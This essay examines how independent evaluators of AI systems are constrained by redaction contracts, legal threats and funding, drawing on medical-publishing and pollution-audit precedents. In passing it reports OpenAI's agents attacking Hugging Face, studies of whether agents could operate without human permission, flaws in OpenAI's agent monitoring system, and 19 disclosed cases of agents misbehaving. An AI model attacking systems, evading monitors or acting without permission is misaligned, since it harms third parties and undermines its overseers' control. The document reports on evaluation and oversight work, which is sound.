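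In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord posted an estimate of how efficiently AI models improve through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. He worked from the slopes of charts with unnumbered axes and concluded that the method might be near its effective limit. The following April, The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that the time for a rapid response had passed and that nobody had independently checked Ord's chain of calculations. Newer studies had since changed the evidence, and The Unjournal asked its advisers whether a review was still worth doing.

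In replies summarised by The Unjournal (2026), respondents were broadly reluctant to take on technical AI safety research and favoured publishing with a single evaluator when necessary. Using one evaluator would save time, but a single referee in the BMJ experiments missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

Reviewers are also in short supply. NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021, more than five times as many as in 2014, and needed over 8,000 unpaid reviewers. Transformer describes overworked academics handing their reviews to ChatGPT, a practice that ICML, another large conference, has condemned. A planned AI alignment journal, announced in *an alignment journal coming soon*, would pay reviewers, credit them by name and automate some of the work.

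Openly using AI may be more promising than banning it. *Just Ask the Model* gave language models a single prompt and found their ratings of papers comparable to those of an additional expert, although the models were uneven at finding the problems the experts had raised. A publisher could use a model for a first pass and save human reviewers for the hard questions. The publisher should avoid using a company's model to judge findings about that company.

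### Months of review and months of relevance

A model can be superseded before referees approve an evaluation of it. The 2021 NeurIPS review took four months, from 28 May to 28 September. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three. In roughly that time after registering their study in March 2026, Thomas and colleagues tested six newly released models that met their conditions.

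Review accounts for only part of the delay, however. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model a medical study named and the study's publication. That gap grew from four months in 2023 to about 18 in 2026, so removing a four-month review would still leave about 14. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap more to researchers' choice of models than to the time research takes, and found that 62 per cent of randomised trials had tested a discontinued family of models.

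Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and compared the models tested with the best one available at the time. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Slow refereeing cannot explain this gap, because it is measured at the time of the test, not at publication. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 18.4 per cent of the papers available in full gave the test date and the researchers had to estimate many of the others. Among 746 papers that stated the date, the gap was only 3.52 points.

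An old result misleads mainly when readers take it for a new one. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Their proposed remedy includes a 13-item checklist for authors, which editors and referees would enforce. A publishing institution would need to record the model's version and test date anyway, so it could print them, with the main settings, next to every headline result.

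How much delay matters depends on the finding. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may stop working within weeks, but a vendor may sell the same hiring software for years, and a rejected applicant's lawsuit concerns the version that rejected her. For urgent findings, a publisher could check the main figures in a few days, publish with the label "full review under way", and update the entry when the referees finished. Reporters might leave out the label, so the publisher would need to send any correction to every outlet that covered the story.

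## Who decides what an AI evaluator may publish

An evaluator can run a sound test and still have no right to publish the result. AI companies usually give outsiders access under a contract that determines whether the company can cut, delay or block the report. Medical researchers argued with drug companies over similar terms in the 1990s, after some companies used them to keep trial results out of journals.

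### The thyroid study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories hired Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid pill, Synthroid, with three rivals. Synthroid dominated the market and cost more than the others. Under the contract, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company.

Each of the 22 women in the study took all four pills in turn, for six weeks each. By the end of 1990 Dong had found that the pills were equivalent. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years telling the university that the study was flawed, but the university's own inquiries found only minor faults. The medical journal JAMA sent the paper to five referees, accepted it and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Boots then invoked the consent clause. The university's lawyers told Dong that the university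 would not help her defend any lawsuit, and she withdrew the paper less than two weeks before publication. Scientists at Boots published their own analysis of her data, which reached the opposite conclusion, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor.

The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. Knoll, which by then owned Synthroid, eventually dropped its objection, and JAMA published the paper in April 1997. Dong and her co-authors estimated that switching patients from Synthroid to the other pills would save $356 million a year. At that rate, the delay of nearly 27 months cost up to about $790 million, although many patients would have stayed with Synthroid. Until 1997, specialists debating how freely patients can change pills did not have her paper, and they continued to disagree after it was published.

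The study had passed peer review, but the consent clause still applied after a successor replaced the company that wrote it. Dong's university left her to face that successor alone.

In September 2001 the committee of medical journal editors that later required trial registration responded to such contracts in a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The editors said they would not review or publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They could also ask an author to sign a statement confirming access to the data and control over the decision to publish. This gave researchers a strong argument against sponsors who wanted a paper in a leading journal, but it put no pressure on sponsors who preferred not to publish.

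In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues reported that 40 of 44 Danish trial protocols from 1994 and 1995 limited the researchers' right to publish. In half of the 44, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting papers mentioned these limits, and protocols from 2004 had similar ones.

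Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) surveyed administrators at 107 American medical schools for *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*. More than 85 per cent would reject a clause that let the sponsor decide whether to publish, but 41 per cent would let the sponsor stop researchers from sharing data with others after the trial. And 69 per cent said that competition for research money pressured them to compromise. Agreements between AI companies and their evaluators seem to have reached about the same point, where few would defend an outright veto but less direct forms of control survive.

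### Two METR reports, term by term

METR, a non-profit evaluator, initially had no right to publish. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements, and asks people not to call that work auditing. By the time it evaluated GPT-5, METR was publishing reports with parts removed. METR's Lucas Sato said the GPT-5 report omitted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of these omissions affected the conclusions.

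Two METR reports from 2026 show the terms in more detail. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| | May report | August report |
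|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One incident at OpenAI |
| Scope | METR designed the exercise | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions |
| Access | Each company's most capable internal model, with its raw reasoning, and other non-public information | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers, over six days on site; no access to the main model involved |
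| Company's power over the text | No approval of the industry-level report, but each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |
| How readers learn of redactions | A note only if METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk | Wording agreed with OpenAI where possible, plus a summary statement |
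| Comments on drafts | One week's notice; minor edits for accuracy and some additions | Corrections, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

The companies could not veto the May report, which was an advance over earlier agreements that had required METR to submit some reports for approval. But any company could leave the exercise silently until it had approved the release of its information. METR names four participants, and a reader cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. The company that expected the worst report would have had the most reason to leave, so the option to leave could produce the same bias as the unpublished antidepressant trials.

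METR is unusually open about how it limits what it publishes. In some cases it withheld unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. A newspaper's lawyer might well have cut the same claims. But METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It attributes such choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies. This is a loss for customers and regulators, who need to know which company did worse.

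The main limit on the August report was its scope. On 28 July, METR had published a list of questions for such investigations. The next day, it agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, six of which closely resembled questions on that list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out METR's questions about whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. Readers could therefore learn a great deal about the period from 26 June to 13 July, but very little about whether it was unusual.

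OpenAI gave METR more data than the original plan required. METR was due to spend two days on site, but after it pointed out gaps in the data in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much larger set of transcripts. OpenAI might not have invited a hostile investigator back.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models, which it needed to read so many transcripts.

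OpenAI also limited how much of the evidence readers could see directly. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others inside curly brackets. These paraphrases depend on METR's interpretation of the originals, and METR marked places where it was unsure what the agent had meant.

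The August report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing further "that was important to our conclusions". This is more than any of the Danish drug papers offered. But a detail that is unimportant to the evaluator's conclusions can still matter to someone else, such as a rejected applicant who needs to know for which job a hiring tool was found to discriminate.

### Whether this counts as independence

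SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedding METR's staff in AI companies and compared the idea to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges argues that accountancy rules would probably disqualify some METR staff from auditing their friends.

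OpenAI could cut text from the August report, end the arrangement or decline to invite METR next time. Critics argued that this gave OpenAI influence over the report even where it removed nothing. Some wanted an investigator with the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board.

METR concedes part of this, writing in May that its pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Its defence is that companies take part voluntarily. In a footnote to the August report, METR says the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions.

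Nobody can test that defence directly, because invitations that companies decide not to send leave no trace. But METR's contracts have not stopped it from publishing things its hosts would dislike. Its August report put the number of agents in the attack at about 700, a figure that OpenAI's own account had left out. In October, according to METR's *Updates* page, it reported several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. It is harder to tell what readers missed, but METR has been open about holding back some claims, which suggests that they missed something.

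### The autumn agreements

Two companies announced closer arrangements with evaluators in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic reasoned that evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions because the company could not publish safety information that would help attackers or competitors. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to work arguably depends on it operationally, however the evaluator is funded.

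METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, discloses in an opening statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

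Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, as it could in the spring, but METR's right to discuss the redactions had changed. In May METR noted redactions only when it thought them highly relevant. By November it had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers now know how much they are taking on trust, which is useful, but it is more than METR's earlier statements implied. Another evaluator could not redo the analysis from the published version.

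The agreement did allow dissent. On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo announced. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

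The ban on removing a finding just because it is unfavourable is better than an open right to redact non-public information, because it gives the evaluator grounds to refuse a redaction. It would be hard to enforce, since almost any embarrassing internal fact is also confidential. Apollo also accepted a new restriction against publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule protects the company from the publication of office gossip, but it may also permanently prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's account of a shortcut that nobody wrote down.

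Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had fallen short. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, but these agreements give only selected access for specific tasks.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who know where to look. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

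OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the specific violations.

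The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department had not removed it after she asked. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers say in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the letter, they also deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site.

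These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have broken a rule by sending something to METR while doing his job in good faith, and the reasons reported for him and for Wang have little in common. An outsider cannot say who is right without the evidence.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees less open with evaluators. The three wrote that abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. OpenAI has not ended the work. METR's report on the monitoring system came out two weeks after their letter, and the new agreement followed in November. But an engineer who has watched METR's contact lose his job may answer the next evaluator's questions more carefully, and that caution would not appear in any redaction statement.

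### Nineteen cases of OpenAI's choosing

OpenAI also publishes findings about itself. By 16 October 2026 it had released 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Such disclosures can teach other developers what to watch for, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing incidents that embarrass it.

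OpenAI nevertheless chose the cases, the timing and the words. The 19 published cases may be nearly all the serious incidents or a small fraction of them, and readers cannot tell which from the cases alone. An evaluator could estimate the share by drawing 200 incidents at random from the company's internal log and applying the company's own criteria for disclosure. If 20 met the criteria and OpenAI had published 12 of those, it would be disclosing about 60 per cent of what it should. The evaluator could publish only that percentage, which would reveal nothing confidential. It would still need some assurance that the log was complete.

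### Auditors with no contract

An external auditor has not negotiated access, so no company can redact its report. The company has other ways to respond.

An auditor may have accepted a contract without noticing, because anyone who opens a chatbot account agrees to terms of service. These often forbid what auditors do, such as getting round safeguards or collecting output automatically. Some software licences also restrict publication. Oracle, for example, has long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Lawyers call this kind of term a DeWitt clause, after a University of Wisconsin professor whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow.

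A company can stop an auditor by closing their account, which is quicker than suing. Facebook closed the accounts of the researchers who were studying its advertising. Midjourney closed the film artist Reid Southen's account after he showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films, and then closed new ones he opened. By then Southen had enough pictures to publish, but an auditor who loses access halfway through a planned test may have only a partial result, and cannot retest the product after the company announces a fix.

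Lawsuits are rarer and more expensive. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech there. X sought millions of dollars for lost advertising, relying largely on a claim that the group had breached a contract by the way it collected data. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required showing that the reports were false. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. It also sued Media Matters, another critic, for business disparagement, a claim similar to defamation. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 while fighting that and other legal battles. Checking every fact would protect a publisher better against a defamation claim than against a claim about how it obtained the data.

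A critic can also be drawn into someone else's lawsuit. While defending itself against Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. One of them, the Midas Project, later accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another of the groups, said the company had also demanded his private messages about that law, which was then still a bill. A court can narrow such a subpoena, but a group with only a few staff has to pay a lawyer to request this.

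*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and others, proposes that AI companies promise to protect researchers in two ways. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would commit not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or give anyone they suspend a reason and an independent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The proposal would not force a company to give anyone special access, and it would leave researchers liable for real harm.

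AI companies have only partly adopted these commitments. OpenAI extended its existing promise to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft, but Longpre and his co-authors thought the scope was still unclear. They also objected that some companies alone decided who was acting in good faith, which gives the least protection to researchers with the most damaging findings. In 2026, HackerOne was still trying to persuade AI companies to make such commitments.

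American law has changed less. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' main difficulties, such as account suspensions, came from companies' terms of service, not from copyright law.

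The European Union's code of practice goes further than either. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone. A company's disclosure policy can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase a serious risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. The promise applies to evaluators the company has accepted, so it may do little for a researcher with an ordinary account. It also covers the most powerful models rather than hiring software.

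### Clauses that would protect publication

An evaluator negotiating access could ask for the following terms, most of which have a precedent in medicine or in the 2026 agreements.

- The evaluator may publish once a fixed review period has passed, and a company that does not reply in time has no further say. Thirty days would usually be enough, with an extension only for a security flaw that the company is still fixing.
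- The company may redact only on listed grounds, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. It must give its reason for each cut, and an unfavourable finding is not a reason.
- The evaluator may mark every redaction where it occurs and explain what it does to the conclusions. An arbitrator, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, decides disputes within a set time.
- The evaluator announces the participants at the start. A company may still withdraw, but the evaluator may report that it did.
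- The evaluator may publish the agreement itself, including any questions the company refused to allow.
- The company may not punish employees for answering the evaluator's questions within agreed rules, and it puts those rules in writing before the work begins.
- The terms bind any later owner of the company, as the consent clause in Dong's contract did to her cost.

The evaluator's own employer would also need to promise to pay for the defence if the company sues. That promise was all Dong lacked, since the paper was finished and a journal had accepted it.

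The right to publish after a deadline and an end to silent withdrawal matter most because they determine whether the public hears anything. A company that accepted both could still remove a lot of evidence, as Anthropic did in November, but readers would know that an assessment took place and what the evaluator concluded.

If one evaluator insists on these terms, a developer can refuse to sign and hire a more accommodating one. Medical schools felt similar pressure to give way to drug companies, and the journal editors got round it by acting together. METR, Apollo and the other assessors could likewise agree to refuse access on weaker terms, and a publishing institution could decline to carry evaluations done under those terms. The assessors have some leverage, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly committed to outside evaluation and would find it awkward to reject every credible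 evaluator.

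## Who pays for watchdogs and what payment does to their findings

An evaluator that turns down a company's terms still has to pay its staff. METR takes no fees from the companies it examines, although it accepts free credits for running their models, so it has to fund salaries from other sources. The people who would gain most from an audit, such as rejected job applicants, seldom pay for one.

### Why the market produces too few investigations

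In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the Stanford economist James Hamilton explains why newspapers can rarely make investigations pay. Finding a story costs the same however many people read it, so small outlets struggle to cover the cost. When a story changes a law or a policy, the benefits also reach people who never buy the paper. Hamilton told ProMarket that the market, left to itself, will not produce as much of this work as society needs.

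In Nieman Reports, Hamilton estimated the value of a Washington Post series about shootings by police in the American capital:

1. At least nine people worked on the series over about eight months. Using the paper's pay scale, Hamilton put the cost at $487,000 in 2013 dollars.
2. The police chief tightened the rules on firing at cars and increased training. Police killed 12 people in 1998 and four in 1999, a fall of eight.
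3. American regulators value a statistical life at $9.2 million, a figure economists derive from the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. Eight lives come to $73.6 million.
4. Subtracting $4.2 million for the extra training leaves $69.4 million, or more than $140 for each dollar the paper spent.

This calculation credits the series with the whole fall in deaths. If it prevented only two of the eight, the return would still be about $29 per dollar. But the series won a Pulitzer Prize, and most investigations achieve much less. Hamilton also studied 12,000 entries to an investigative reporting competition. He told CJR (*Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting*, 2017) that nearly 15 per cent had led to investigations by others and just over 1 per cent to new laws. If a paper had to fund 20 projects as expensive as the Post's to get one such success, the return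 would fall to about $7 per dollar.

A story that greatly benefits the public may earn its publisher little. The News and Observer spent $216,500 on a 2008 series about North Carolina's probation system. Hamilton estimated that each dollar spent produced $287 in net public benefit in the first full year of reforms. Only 6 per cent of the state's households paid for the printed paper. A tenth of the net benefit would have been enough for the paper to nearly double its newsroom.

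AI audits have the same problem. Suppose an audit of the hypothetical hiring tool cost $200,000 and led to a repair worth $400 to each of 5,000 applicants, or $2 million in total. If 100 applicants bought a $50 subscription out of gratitude, the publisher would recover $5,000.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Companies often pay for their own audits when the public does not. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, to test how this affects audit findings.

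Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution board. The average fee plants reported was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). Researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

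- They chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

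Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings of particulate matter (soot and dust) fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of particulate readings as over the limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Across all pollutants, those auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at plants in the new one, so the improvement seems to come from better incentives rather than better auditors.

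Plants in the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 per cent. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the effect falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because Gujarat's regulator punished extreme pollution far more often. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times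 the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes probably depend on one another. A plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if engineers recheck some readings, and if nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can take the fixed fee and invent the numbers.

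Gujarat nevertheless adopted only some of these measures. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but had not begun on-site rechecks by 2019. Even honest audits help only if the regulator uses them. A Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016) recounts that manufacturers had complained the pollution board did nothing with the audits, and that in 2010 a court ordered the board to stop letting the data "collect dust".

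### What carries over to AI

New York employers choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools, just as Gujarat's plants chose and paid theirs. Few of the ratios the employers published were bad. Employers may have withheld audits with bad results. Auditors may also have made results look better than they were, but nobody repeated the audits to check.

The city could copy most of the Gujarat reform. It could charge each employer a fixed fee, draw the auditor from an approved list, and have a second auditor repeat one audit in five. If an audit cost $20,000 and a recheck $10,000, the rechecks would add 10 per cent to the total bill. Software is also easier to recheck than a chimney's emissions, provided the vendor keeps the version and the records that the first auditor used.

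Random assignment suits the leading AI developers less well because there are few of them and few organisations can assess them. An assessor may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Rechecking a judgement, such as whether a model's risks are low, is also less decisive than rechecking a chemical concentration.

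The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked changes what they report. But the auditors sent their reports to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, and the experiment did not involve publishing them, so it does not show that companies would respond to honest reports without such a regulator.

### How other watchdogs raise money

Private auditors usually take their fees from the organisation they audit. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. Raji and colleagues found that payment typically depends on whether the inspector is a private firm, as with children's toys, or a public agency, as with nursing homes. Watchdogs that publish for a wider audience have tried several other arrangements.

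| Watchdog | Who pays | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Members and donors; no advertising | Neglecting products that members do not buy |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Car insurers | Neglecting harms that do not lead to claims |
| ProPublica | Donors, large and small | Avoiding subjects that embarrass a major donor |
| The Markup | Mainly large donors | Running short when a big gift ends |
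| Credit rating agencies | Mostly the borrowers they rate | Flattering the client |
| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Losing its only funder |

The best evidence of harm concerns credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of how two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Another study they cite found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

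Consumer Reports avoids this conflict by buying the products it tests and refusing advertising. But its members want advice about cars and washing machines, and few would pay for tests of software that only employers buy. A similar organization that specialized in this software could sell subscriptions to employers, although it would then have a reason to keep its findings from everyone else.

The funders of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety save money when cars get safer. In 2012 the institute introduced a crash test that hits the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. Four years later it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one performed equally well. Steady funding let the institute discover that manufacturers had mainly strengthened the side it tested. It began rating the passenger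 side in 2017.

Insurers could have a similar interest in hiring software, since many employers buy insurance against discrimination claims. But some insurers have sought permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that does not cover those claims gains nothing by preventing them.

ProPublica started in 2008 with a commitment of about $10 million a year from Herbert and Marion Sandler, who had made their fortune in mortgage lending. This was awkward funding for a newsroom covering a mortgage crisis. ProPublica has since attracted many smaller donors, so offending one of them puts less of its budget at risk. The Markup began with a $20 million gift from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, and in 2024 became part of CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California. The merger kept the work going, but a publisher that promises to keep archives and retest products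 for years needs more secure funding.

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Money already in the trust protects the board from sudden retaliation, but Meta decides whether to add more. Owono, a board member and therefore not neutral, writes in Just Security that Meta is still the only contributor and that this has not compromised the board's independence. She too regards the dependence as a weakness.

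### Grading the AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the best-known scorecard of AI companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C+ for Anthropic, a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. In the institute's summary, no company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for AI that could escape human control.

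There is little sign that bad grades make companies safer. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed Meta among the worst performers in December, and Meta later rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. But the bad grade may not have prompted the framework, since legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching and other companies published fuller frameworks too. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

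The institute's money has come largely from a few people. According to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, it takes no donations from Big Tech, but Elon Musk paid for its first research grants and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a major unconditional gift in 2021. The institute sold Buterin's gift for about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement* shows that in 2022 it received only $21,898 in donations and gave $372.7 million to other charities. By 2024 it had revenue of $21.3 million and expenses of $17.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in its database of tax filings.

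Neither donor seems to have bought favourable treatment. The reviewers gave xAI, which Musk founded, a failing grade. Buterin attached no conditions to his gift, and he now says that the institute has moved towards political advocacy and that he is no longer closely aligned with it.

The institute's own views are a more serious concern. In 2023 it called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and it now decides what the index measures and convenes the reviewers who grade the companies. One reviewer runs Encode, a campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed. OpenAI still came second, but the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether any hostility lowered its score. One reviewer could change a company's overall grade. Anthropic scored 2.66, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and on the usual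 American scale a B− starts at 2.7. If one of the seven reviewers had marked Anthropic a step higher in every domain, it would probably have got a B−. Publishing the individual grades without names would show readers how much the reviewers disagreed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is narrower in scope, which leaves less room for opinion. It counts how many of 100 items of information a company discloses about its model and business. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

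The 2024 rise is unusually direct evidence that companies respond to a scorecard. The researchers asked 14 developers to report on themselves, and each disclosed an average of about 17 items that it had not previously made public. The later fall is harder to interpret because some of the 18-point drop must come from changes to the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that progress had deteriorated, but it also introduced new indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that the team made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Companies can also decline to help. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven of the 13 companies submitted reports in 2025, and the researchers wrote the other six, including Anthropic's.

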